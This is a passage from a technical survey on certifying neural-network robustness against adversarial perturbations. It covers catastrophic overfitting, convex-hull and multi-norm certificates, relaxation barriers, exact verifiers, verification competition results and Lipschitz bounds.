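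The gradient alignment of a CIFAR-10 network trained at radius 8/255 fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch, around epoch 23. Accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped from 40.1% to zero. Accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone who tested only with that attack would have thought the network had improved. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting.

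The same collapse occurred in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, which was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies fine noise. On a clean image its sums were mostly negative, so its units were off, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The mechanism is the same as in the running example, except that many units switch at once inside a small ball.

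Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that the Euclidean length of a perturbation matters even when its l-infinity norm is fixed. For a smooth function, the error of the tangent plane grows roughly with the square of that length, and they observed a similar pattern in ReLU networks. Earlier work had recommended starting the single-step attack from a random point, which shortens the perturbation on average. Shortening the step from 8/255 to 7/255 without randomness worked about as well. With training stopped before any collapse, accuracy under attack was 45.35% with the shorter step, 45.60% with the random start, and 36.35% with the full step.

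For a general set, two perturbations with the same gauge can have very different linearisation errors. In the running example's box, (0.1, 0) and (0, 1.5) both have gauge 1, but the second has 225 times the squared length of the first.

Penalising low gradient alignment prevented single-step training from collapsing at every radius tested on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, though training took about three times as long. On ImageNet, single-step training did not collapse at radii of 2/255 and 4/255 even without the penalty.

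More recent studies have looked for warning signs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, the single-step attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. *SORA* (2026) attributes such cases to high curvature along the gradient, because a step in the direction of steepest increase can lower the loss only if the loss bends back down within that step. It also introduces a measure, PertAlign, which fell along with robustness to multi-step attacks in several architectures and datasets, and uses it to shorten the training step where the curvature is high.

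None of these measurements can replace a proof, because gradient alignment is an average over random points and the estimate of E comes from a search.

### From a set to its convex hull

A linear function has the same minimum on a set as on the set's convex hull. Every point of the hull is a weighted average of points in the set, and the function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those points, which cannot be lower than the lowest of them. A concave function's value is at least this average, so its minimum is also the same on both sets. The running example has a concave margin, so it cannot show what goes wrong for other networks.

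Consider instead the margin

m(d) = 1.1 − d1 + |d2 − 0.5|,

where a network can compute the absolute value as ReLU(d2 − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − d2). The attacker may use any perturbation in the l1 ball of radius 1.5 or in the l-infinity ball of radius 1. The margin is at least 0.1 on both balls, so the input is safe. The hull of the two balls also contains (1.25, 0.5), the midpoint of (1.5, 0) and (1, 1). At that point the margin is −0.15.

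Certifying two balls separately therefore does not certify their convex hull. A certificate for the hull would cover both balls, but none exists here.

This also restricts how bound propagation can handle a set that is not convex. Bound propagation computes each unit's limits by minimising linear functions, which have the same minimum on the set as on its convex hull. Its linear bounds therefore hold on the hull too, and any certificate from a single pass also covers the hull. If the hull contains a misclassified point, a single pass cannot certify the original set.

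In the example, both units take lower lines, with slopes a and b. Substituting these lines gives the bound 1.1 − d1 + c(d2 − 0.5), where c = a − b can be any number from −1 to 1.

| c | Minimum over the l1 ball | Minimum over the l-infinity ball | Minimum over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

No single slope c gives a lower bound above −0.15 for both balls together, and −0.15 is the margin at (1.25, 0.5). Two passes with different slopes certify each ball with its true minimum of 0.1. So a union of convex sets needs a separate certificate for each set, and the union's critical scale is the smallest of the sets' critical scales.

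### Robustness to several norms at once

The hull is useful because it contains balls of other norms that are much larger than those inside the union. Let the l1 ball have radius ε1 and the l-infinity ball radius ε∞, with neither ball inside the other. The support function of the hull is the larger of ε1‖g‖∞ and ε∞‖g‖₁. Since ‖g‖₂² is at most ‖g‖∞ · ‖g‖₁,

√(ε1·ε∞) · ‖g‖₂ ≤ max(ε1‖g‖∞, ε∞‖g‖₁).

The left side is the support function of the l2 ball of radius √(ε1·ε∞). One closed convex set contains another exactly when its support function is at least as large as the other's at every g, so the hull contains this l2 ball.

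Croce and Hein derive the exact radii for every p strictly between 1 and infinity. With 1/p + 1/q = 1 and α the fractional part of ε1/ε∞, the largest lp ball inside the hull has radius

ε1 / (ε1/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q).

In n dimensions, the largest l2 ball inside the union has radius √(ε∞² + (ε1 − ε∞)²/(n − 1)), which shrinks towards ε∞ as n grows. For a 784-pixel handwritten-digit image with ε1 = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, the union contains an l2 ball of radius 0.105 and its convex hull contains one of radius 0.316.

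A linear classifier that is robust on both balls is therefore robust to every l2 perturbation shorter than 0.316, but for a network the same two certificates guarantee robustness only up to 0.105. Using the hull's radius for a network would be unsound. In the two-dimensional example above, the formula gives an l2 radius of 1.34, but the perturbation (1.24, 0.5) is slightly shorter and has a margin of −0.14.

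Croce and Hein use the hull's radius only where a network is linear. The region in which no unit switches is convex, so if it contains both balls, it also contains their hull. The classifier is linear within that region, so robustness on the two balls extends to the hull. Their training penalty, MMR-Universal, is based on this argument and pushes the nearest switching boundaries and decision boundaries away from each training image in both the l1 and the l-infinity norm.

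The networks were evaluated by certifying the l1, l2 and l-infinity balls separately, using Wong and Kolter's bound and the exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of images certified for all three balls.

| Dataset | l1, l2 and l-infinity radii | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified, MMR-Universal | Certified, best other training method | Limit from attack, MMR-Universal |
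|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 96.96 | 79.2 | 0.1 | 87.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 81.43 | 47.1 | 13.2 | 56.5 |
| German traffic signs | 3, 0.2, 4/255 | 84.02 | 47.6 | 19.1 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 53.04 | 35.4 | 2.0 | 36.2 |

The other training methods targeted a single norm or aimed only to resist attacks. On MNIST, a network adversarially trained on all three balls resisted the attacks on 95.1% of images, but the verifiers certified none of them. The new penalty also reduced accuracy on unperturbed images, especially on CIFAR-10, where a normally trained network reached 76.71%.

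### Few-pixel attacks

If an attacker may change any k pixels, the perturbation set is a far larger union, with one piece for each set of k pixels. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the convex hull of this union exactly.

Suppose pixel i can change by any amount from −a_i to b_i. Let r_i be the share of the available range that a perturbation uses: d_i/b_i for an increase and −d_i/a_i for a decrease. A pixel with brightness 0.9 can rise by 0.1 or fall by 0.9, and either change uses its whole range. The hull contains every perturbation for which no r_i exceeds 1 and the r_i add up to at most k. It is therefore the intersection of a box and an l1-like polytope that can be asymmetric. By the rule for intersections, its gauge is

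γ(d) = the larger of max r_i and (r_1 + … + r_n)/k.

For example, with three pixels that can each change by up to 1 in either direction and k = 2, the perturbation (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has gauge 0.75, so it lies in the hull even though it changes all three pixels.

The hull has this form because every corner of the intersection is a perturbation the attacker can make. If a point has some r_i strictly between 0 and 1 and the total is below k, that pixel can change slightly in either direction without the point leaving the set. If the total is exactly k, a second r_i must also be fractional, because k is a whole number, and either one can increase slightly while the other decreases by the same amount. In both cases the point is in the middle of a segment inside the set, so it is not a corner. At every corner, therefore, at most k pixels use their whole range and the rest stay unchanged.

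The minimum of a linear function over the hull is easy to compute. The contribution of pixel i is the lowest value that g_i·d_i can take within the pixel's range. The minimum is the sum of the k lowest contributions, because the attacker can change only k pixels. Minimizing over the l1-like polytope alone gives k times the lowest contribution, and minimizing over the box alone gives the sum of all the contributions. The table compares the rules for k = 2, and its last column uses the contributions to one unit in a small network that Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen work through.

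| Set | Rule | Contributions −3, −2, −2, −1 | Contributions −1.4, −3, −11.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | sum of the k lowest | −5 | −14.55 |
| l1-like polytope | k times the lowest | −6 | −23.10 |
| Box | sum of all | −8 | −15.95 |

In their network, the rule for the hull proves that the output is at least 0.05, which is enough to certify it. The box gives a lower bound of only −1, and the polytope also fails. For colour images the rule is the same, except that a pixel's contribution is the sum over its three colour channels.

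Volume is a poor guide to how well one set can substitute for another. The relative difference in volume between the polytope and the hull shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. But linear functions take their extreme values at corners, and the polytope has corners where a single pixel changes by k times its valid range. These spikes determine the bound even though they have almost no volume. In experiments on random subsets of up to 200 pixels, the polytope certified fewer cases than even the box when k was above 4.

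Exact bounds over the hull still do not certify most whole images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested eight networks with k = 1, the smallest possible budget, on the first 100 test images for each. On five MNIST networks, single-pass bound propagation certified 0 to 94 images, while an exact verifier showed that 93 to 97 were safe. On two Fashion-MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network, bound propagation certified none, although 61 to 83 were safe. It is unclear from these counts whether the hulls contained errors or the relaxation inside the network was too loose.

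Smaller hulls help with both problems. CoVerD, a complete verifier for few-pixel attacks, chooses groups of pixels so that every set of k pixels lies within at least one group. It tries to certify each group and divides those that fail. The original version had to let all the pixels in a group change at once. With the new rule, CoVerD can bound the hull of k-pixel changes within the group, so it can certify larger groups and needs fewer of them. This made it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on the hardest benchmarks for each network, with a geometric mean speedup of 3.16. It was sometimes slower, but only on cases that both versions finished within minutes.

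### The barrier for relaxations of single units

Even when the perturbation set is convex, the set of values it produces at a hidden layer is generally not convex. A convex relaxation encloses those values in a larger convex set, and the added points can prevent a proof of robustness even when the classifier is robust.

The triangle relaxation, which relaxes each ReLU separately, fails even for a network that computes the maximum of two numbers. Suppose x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 1 and the margin is 1.2 − max(x1, x2), which is never below 0.2. A network can compute the maximum as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The difference x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1, so the top side of the triangle bounds the ReLU's output by 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5. Adding x2 gives 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1). The resulting lower bound on the margin is −0.3, so the relaxation cannot certify the network.

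*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof by Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two numbers, however it is constructed, has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation. This limit, known as the single-neuron convex barrier, applies to every method that treats units separately, because the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single unit.

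A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link a unit to other values in its layer. Here the unit's output is at most 1 − x2, because it equals x1 − x2 with x1 at most 1 when the unit is active, and 0 with x2 at most 1 when it is inactive. The maximum is therefore at most x2 + (1 − x2) = 1, and the bound on the margin is exactly 0.2. The triangle relaxation cannot include this constraint because it involves x2 separately from the unit's input, x1 − x2.

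Joint constraints also make the bound exact in the running example. The sum of the two outputs never exceeds 2.6 on the box, and adding this constraint raises the lower bound on the margin from 0.2375, which the triangles gave, to the true minimum of 0.4. With a single hidden layer, the tightest joint relaxation is always exact, because the margin is a linear function of that layer's outputs and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

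### Why joint relaxations also fail

Once there is a second hidden layer, the margin is no longer linear in the outputs of the first, and the hull can contain errors that the network never makes. The following example adapts a construction by Mao and colleagues. Let d be a single number between −1 and 1, let the first layer compute u1 = ReLU(d + 1) and u2 = ReLU(d), and let the margin be

m = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 0.5| − 0.2,

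where a second layer computes the absolute values.

As d goes from −1 to 1, the pair (u1, u2) moves in straight lines from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The margin along this path is never below 0.3. But the midpoint of its endpoints is (1, 0.5), where the formula gives −0.2, and every convex set that contains the path contains this midpoint. A relaxation that treats one layer at a time passes a convex set containing the path to the second layer, so its bound cannot be higher than −0.2, however many units it considers jointly.

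The hull counterexample recurs here because the first layer maps a convex input set to a nonconvex one. The argument applies to any convex relaxation that treats each layer separately, including SDP-CROWN, even though SDP-CROWN jointly limits the sums within a layer.

Mao and colleagues prove that for any convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and any amount of error, there is a network on which even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is off by at least that amount. Scaling up the last layer's weights makes the absolute error as large as desired. A separate construction does the same for the relative error, which is the width of the computed range of outputs divided by the width of the true range.

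Relaxing all the layers together gives exact bounds, but relaxing consecutive layers together is not enough if each group is limited to a fixed share of the layers below 100%. To prove this, Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the part of the network that bends the set and the part that is sensitive to the bend. With enough of these layers, no group of the permitted size includes both parts, and the bound is as bad as before. They call this limit the universal convex barrier and extend the result on absolute error to sigmoid and tanh networks.

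Exact verification is NP-hard, so it would be no surprise if every fast relaxation failed on some network. This theorem is stronger because it holds even if the relaxation has unlimited computing time. But it is a worst-case result that relies on specially constructed networks. It does not show how large the error is on trained networks, for which joint relaxations have often been considerably tighter in practice.

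### What restores completeness

Splitting the input set at d = 0 fixes the last example. The pair (u1, u2) follows one straight segment for d ≤ 0 and the other for d ≥ 0, so neither half has a bend for the hull to cut across. Bounding each half separately gives the true minimum of 0.3, and in this case even the triangle relaxation is enough.

Mao and colleagues show that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation is exact if the input set is split into convex polytopes that remain convex polytopes as they pass through the network. Splitting on the sign of each unit's pre-activation always achieves this, because a unit is linear where its pre-activation keeps the same sign. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that each split removes one unit's relaxation error but creates more cases, so the verifier's speed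 depends on which units it splits first.

A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases. For a network that computes the maximum of n numbers by comparing them one after another, splitting with a single-neuron relaxation takes 2^(n−1) cases, while the tightest joint relaxation needs no split. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, joint relaxations need no more cases than single-neuron ones. In counting cases, they assume that a single-neuron method keeps splitting until no unit can switch. A verifier that only has to prove a positive margin can stop earlier, so the advantage in practice may be smaller.

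Rewriting the network can also restore completeness. If the true minimum and maximum of the output are known, one can add two ReLU units that clip the output to this range. The clipping never changes the output, but it makes the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation return exact bounds. This is circular as a verification method because it requires those bounds in advance. It matters for theory because it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some ReLU network that a joint relaxation can bound exactly, whereas single-neuron relaxations cannot do this even for the maximum of two numbers. Mao and colleagues suggest that training networks with joint relaxations may therefore produce models that are easier to certify, but they have not tested this.

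The main obstacle to joint relaxations is the computation they require. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes selecting a small number of units heuristically, computing joint constraints only for them, and using single-neuron bounds for the rest. The paper describes this as a way to circumvent the convex relaxation barrier. The method does circumvent the single-neuron barrier, since its bounds can be tighter than any triangle relaxation allows, but the universal barrier still applies, and a complete verifier also has to split.

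## Exact verification over a convex set

Exact verifiers close the gap left by convex relaxations by splitting the problem into cases, in each of which the network is linear. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so most of the work in designing these verifiers goes into reducing how many cases they must check.

### Solving the running example

The example's margin is concave, so its minimum over the scaled box tC lies at a corner. The two worst corners are (0.1t, 1.5t) and (0.1t, −1.5t). At the first, the sums inside the units are 1 + 1.6t and 1 − 1.4t. For t above 0.714, the second unit is off and the margin is 3 − (1 + 1.6t) = 2 − 1.6t. The margin reaches zero at the critical scale, t = 1.25, where the perturbation (0.125, 1.875) makes the first unit output 3 and the two classes tie.

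Few networks have a concave margin, but any ReLU network becomes linear once we fix which units are active. Two units give four cases:

| Active units | Condition on d2 | Margin | Minimum over C | Smallest gauge of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | between −1 − d1 and 1 + d1 | 1 − 2d1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| First only | at least 1 + d1 | 2 − d1 − d2 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| Second only | at most −1 − d1 | 2 − d1 + d2 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
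| Neither | between 1 + d1 and −1 − d1 | 3 | impossible in C | no errors |

The minimum margin over C is 0.4, the smallest entry in the fourth column. The critical scale is the smallest entry in the last column, so it can be found without bisection by minimising the gauge over the errors in each case. Both calculations work for any convex C because each case adds only linear inequalities. If C is a polytope, they are linear programmes.

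### Why the problem is hard

With k units that can switch, there may be up to 2^k cases. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) cites results that computing the robust radius of a ReLU network is NP-complete for the l-infinity norm and that even approximating it is hard for the l1 norm. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

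Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that illustrates the l-infinity result by turning 3-SAT logic puzzles into networks with one hidden layer. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means determining whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "p or not q or r", and is satisfied when at least one of them holds.

A single margin can encode the puzzle. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The clause above contributes ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q) − r), which is 1 if an assignment violates the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. Each input x_i also contributes ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(2x_i − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The margin is the sum of these terms, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when every input is 0 or 1 and the assignment satisfies every clause. Certifying the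 box therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Certification is at least as hard for any family of sets that includes boxes, such as polytopes given by inequalities.

The l2 ball is no easier, even for concave margins. Suppose the margin is c − |a_1·d| − … − |a_k·d|. Each absolute value is the larger of a_j·d and −a_j·d, so the worst drop over C is

the maximum of σ(±a_1 ± a_2 … ± a_k) over all choices of signs.

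Given a graph, let each vector a_j represent a node and each feature represent an edge. The feature's entry is 1 in the vector for one endpoint of the edge, −1 in the vector for the other, and 0 in the rest. For the unit l2 ball, σ² is then four times the number of edges between nodes with a plus sign and nodes with a minus sign. Maximising that number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

The shape of C can also make exact verification easy. Minimizing a concave margin over the convex hull of K listed points takes K evaluations, and minimizing it over an l1 ball in n dimensions takes 2n, one for each corner.

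### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unit that can switch a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's sum z lies between l and u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, these conditions force y = z, and when a = 0 they force y = 0. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 recovers the triangle relaxation. Units that cannot switch need no such variable, so tight bounds l and u make the programme smaller.

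The perturbation set enters as constraints on d, which makes this method unusually flexible. A polytope given by inequalities can be entered directly, and a hull of points needs one weight per point. An intersection needs the constraints of both sets, which avoids the search for a good split that the support function requires. The programme can also find the critical scale by minimising t subject to a_k·d ≤ t·b_k and a margin of at most zero, provided the bounds l and u are valid for every t considered. Jordan and colleagues note that, for the l2 norm, the solver must also be able to minimise a quadratic function.

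In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues reported an exact verifier two to three orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier one, and they verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. The total number of ReLUs is a poor measure of difficulty, however, because only those that can switch between active and inactive within the set require a binary variable.

### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier first computes a lower bound over the whole set. If the bound is positive, the set is certified. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two, usually by the sign of one unit's sum, and bounds each part separately. It discards parts with a positive bound and keeps splitting the others until none remain or it finds a real error. General solvers for mixed-integer programmes also work this way, but they solve a linear programme for each part. Specialised verifiers instead use bound propagation,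 which can process many parts at once on a graphics processor.

At scale 1.2, the bound for the running example is −0.10. Splitting on the second unit gives a bound of 0.08 where that unit is off, which certifies that part. Where it is on, the first unit can still switch and the bound is still negative. Splitting this part on the first unit gives bounds of 0.76 and 0.08, so three parts are enough to certify the set.

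The leading verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. The β refers to its method for including the conditions from earlier splits in bound propagation. Suppose a unit's sum z is at most zero in some part of C. For any β ≥ 0, adding βz to the margin m cannot raise it there, so a lower bound on m + βz over all of C is also a lower bound on m in that part. The calculation still ends with the support function of C. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, and the verifier adjusts β by gradient ascent to tighten it.

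Cutting planes reduce the number of splits. A cutting plane is an inequality that every actual output of the network satisfies but the current relaxed solution violates. The limit on the two units' total output, which made the running example's bound exact at scale 1, is one such inequality. At scale 1.2, it raises the bound to the true minimum of 0.08 without any split. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN includes two methods that use such inequalities, one of which infers them from the branch-and-bound search.

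Domain clipping removes the part of a set that the current bound already proves safe. The triangles at scale 1.2 give m ≥ 0.08 − 1.52d1, so an error is possible only if d1 is at least 0.053. Keeping only that strip discards 72% of the box. The units' limits are tighter on the strip, and recomputing the bound there gives m ≥ 0.026, so one clip certifies a set that otherwise took two splits. For a general C, the clipped set is the intersection of C with a half-space, so it is still convex.

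Clipping was new in α,β-CROWN's entry to the previous year's competition. The tool's developers say in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that clipping cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half when they verified the stability of neural controllers. This figure is their own and is for a favourable case.

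A verifier can also split C itself, which works well when the network has few inputs. If C is a box, each half is also a box and the formulas stay the same, but computing the support function of half an ellipsoid requires an extra optimisation.

### Growing a ball through the linear regions

Jordan and colleagues compute the robust radius geometrically. The settings of the units divide the input space into polytopes, and the network is linear on each. Their algorithm, GeoCert, starts in the polytope that contains x and works outwards:

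1. Compute the distance from x to each side of the current polytope, and add the sides to a queue.
2. Take the nearest side from the queue.
3. If the predicted class changes there, stop. The distance to that side is the robust radius.
4. Otherwise, cross into the polytope on the other side and return to step 1.

The distances that come off the queue never decrease, so the latest one is always a lower bound on the radius. The method relies on the polytopes of a ReLU network meeting face to face. The boundary of the explored region therefore consists of whole sides of the explored polytopes, and it has no more pieces than those polytopes have sides. For an arbitrary union of polytopes, the number of pieces can be exponential in the dimension.

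With the gauge as the distance, the search takes three steps on the running example. The two nearest sides, where one unit switches off, are both at gauge 0.625. Crossing them opens two regions in which the classes tie at gauge 1.25. That is the next value in the queue, so the search stops there without entering the region where both units are off.

Jordan and colleagues apply the algorithm to lp norms, but their proof of correctness requires only that the function never decrease along a straight line away from x. A gauge has this property, even if it is not symmetric, because γ(sd) = sγ(d) for s > 0. By a separate lemma, if two polytopes meet only in a set at least two dimensions smaller than the space, such as a corner, then any ball contained in their union must lie in one of them. The lemma relies on the triangle inequality, which gauges satisfy, and on the ball having an interior, which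 it does not have when C is flat. If some features cannot change, C is flat, so one should fix those features first and run the algorithm on the rest.

The speed-ups also work with gauges. The distance to the hyperplane a·d = b, with b > 0, becomes b/σ(a) instead of b divided by the dual norm of a. This is a lower bound on the distance to any side that lies in the hyperplane, and it is quick to compute. The algorithm can also order the sides by γ(d) + m(x + d)/L, where L is an upper bound on how fast the margin falls per unit of gauge. The inequality g·d ≤ σ(g)·γ(d) ensures that this sum never decreases along a line from x. The sum equals the gauge wherever the margin is zero, so the final answer is the same. With this ordering, the search starts from the lower bound m(x)/L, which is 1/1.6 = 0.625 in the running example.

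Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with mixed-integer programming on 128 images of the digits 1 and 7. The table gives average radii and times per image. The quick bound comes from Fast-Lip, an incomplete method that takes about 0.01 seconds.

| Hidden units | Norm | Quick bound | Exact radius | GeoCert | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in three layers | l-infinity | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
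| 70 in three layers | l2 | 1.289 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 in two layers | l-infinity | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 40 in two layers | l2 | 1.319 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

GeoCert was slower in every row, and these networks were tiny even for 2019. Its advantage is that it still gives a lower bound if it has to stop early. On a network with 60 hidden units, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had proved larger radii on every image, such as 2.25 versus 2.0. Part of that gap may come from the test itself, because the mixed-integer solver tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

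The basic version of GeoCert must visit every polytope that the ball touches, so for large networks it is mainly of historical and theoretical interest. Its exact distances are still useful for checking attacks. The nearest errors GeoCert found were on average 31.6% closer in l2 distance than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard method for finding small perturbations.

### Min-max representations

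Changing how we write the network can make the exact problem convex. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the fact that every ReLU network with one output equals

g(x) = min over i of max over j of (a_ij·x + b_ij)

for some finite collection of linear functions. The running example needs only the minimum, because −ReLU(z) is the smaller of 0 and −z. Its margin is therefore the smallest of 3, 2 − d1 − d2, 2 − d1 + d2 and 1 − 2d1 everywhere. Minimising each function over the whole box gives 3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Unlike in the earlier table, there is no need to restrict each function to its own region.

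In general, each inner maximum is a convex function. Anderson and colleagues combine the pieces into one convex programme that minimises a weighted average of their values, with a separate point in the attack set for each piece. A weighted average cannot be lower than its lowest term, so all the weight at the optimum falls on the pieces that reach the lowest value, and their points are worst-case attacks.

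The guarantee requires a bounded set and a dual programme with a point that strictly satisfies its nonlinear constraints. Writing out the dual also requires removing redundant linear functions, which does not change the model. The attack set can be any convex set for which the necessary transforms can be computed. For a gauge γ, the constraint on the point x_i with weight λ_i is γ(x_i − λ_i·x) ≤ λ_i, where x is the unperturbed input. This is the norm constraint with γ in place of the norm, and it follows from positive homogeneity.

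One can also minimise each piece over the set separately and take the lowest result. This means solving one convex programme per piece, and it does not need the condition on the dual.

This is consistent with the hardness results, because converting an ordinary network to min-max form can produce exponentially many pieces. Anderson and colleagues therefore train models in min-max form from the start. Their classifier for the digits 3 and 8 takes the minimum of 15 pieces, each a maximum of 15 linear functions. Certifying one image at one l-infinity radius took 0.48 seconds on average, compared with 3.67 seconds for α,β-CROWN on an ordinary network with 100 hidden units and similar accuracy. The min-max model also had larger certified radii, but the two models were trained with different attack radii, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the verifier.

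In a second experiment, they certified a small simulated driving controller over a four-dimensional box of positions and speeds. The controller brakes whenever another vehicle is approaching or occupying the intersection. The method handles only one output so far, which limits classification to two classes.

### What current verifiers can solve

The 2026 competition is the best available measure of current practice. Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools in the main track on 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 instances, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit. The table includes the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting.

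| Tool | Solved | Share of instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong or missing a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The shares are approximate, because the published statistics list 25 benchmarks for Vibecheck, but the track had only 24. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the advanced methods matter mostly for proving safety. α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second. Vibecheck, which was new, combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

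The competition does not yet require tools to supply a checkable proof when they answer "safe". SobolBox, which came twelfth, bases this answer on sampled outputs, and its developer acknowledges that the method is unsound. Requiring proofs is one of the organisers' longer-term goals.

The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million and include fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, vision transformers and networks with binary weights. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs each. Some of its 186 instances originally took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a time limit of about two minutes per instance.

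The 94% share is a poor guide to how many ordinary test images verifiers can decide, because several benchmarks exclude instances that are too easy and others are deliberately small. A separate test of α,β-CROWN is a better guide. It covered six convolutional networks trained to be certifiable, with 10,000 images per network from CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier left 5% of cases undecided overall and 14% on the worst network. The competition used 60 instances from these networks, chosen to include many slow or undecided ones, and the best tool solved 63% of them.

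Nearly all the input sets are boxes, although many are not l-infinity balls around an image. In a sentence classification benchmark, each set is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a sentence's paraphrases, so its width varies by coordinate. Another benchmark perturbs anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 values of an image. A benchmark on camera movement uses the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves, which replaces a curved set with a larger box. The clearest exception comes from control theory, where some sets are nonconvex rings between two levels of a function. None of the input sets that Ladner and colleagues describe is an l2 ball or an ellipsoid, so the rankings are weak evidence of how well the tools would handle those shapes.

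A tool that accepts only boxes can also handle a convex set C that is the image of a box under a linear map, if the map is added in front of the network as an extra layer. For example, the earlier attacker who shifts the brightness of the whole picture and also changes each pixel has such a set. The box has one more dimension than the picture, for the brightness shift.

For a polytope given by inequalities, one can copy the inputs to the output and check whether any point in an enclosing box satisfies every inequality and has a margin of at most zero. This encoding is exact, but a tool that bounds each output separately makes poor use of the inequalities and may need many more splits. Two of the competition's benchmarks use similar techniques, one to compare outputs with inputs and the other to exclude non-integer inputs. VNN-LIB 2.0, the new version of the competition's input language, lets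 users write linear constraints directly.

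## Certificates from Lipschitz constants, convex margins and random smoothing

Bound propagation and exact verification both track every unit in the network. Other certificates need much less information: a limit on how fast the margin can fall, the gradient of a margin known to be convex, or counts of the labels a classifier gives to noisy copies of the input. However, the developer usually has to build or train the classifier to suit the certificate.

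### A Lipschitz constant for a gauge

Let L be the largest value of σ(−g) over all the gradients g that the margin has anywhere. Then

m(x + d) ≥ m(x) − L·γ(d), whenever γ(d) is finite.

To prove this bound, we split the segment from x to x + d into finitely many pieces on which the ReLU network is linear. On a piece that makes up a fraction s of the segment and where the margin has gradient g, the margin changes by s·(g·d). The inequality between gauge and support function gives −g·d ≤ σ(−g)·γ(d) ≤ L·γ(d), so the margin falls by at most s·L·γ(d) on that piece. The fractions add up to 1, so the margin falls by at most L·γ(d) in total. Every d in tC has a gauge of at most t, so the critical scale is at least m(x)/L.

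The margin in the running example has four possible gradients:

| Active units | Gradient g | σ(−g) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (−2, 0) | 0.2 |
| First only | (−1, −1) | 1.6 |
| Second only | (−1, 1) | 1.6 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

Hence L = 1.6, and the certified scale m(x)/L is 0.625, half the true value of 1.25. GeoCert's search could start from this scale. The bound is loose because it assumes that the margin falls at the steepest rate from the start. On the way to the nearest error, the margin falls by only 0.2 per unit of scale until one of the network's units switches off at scale 0.714.

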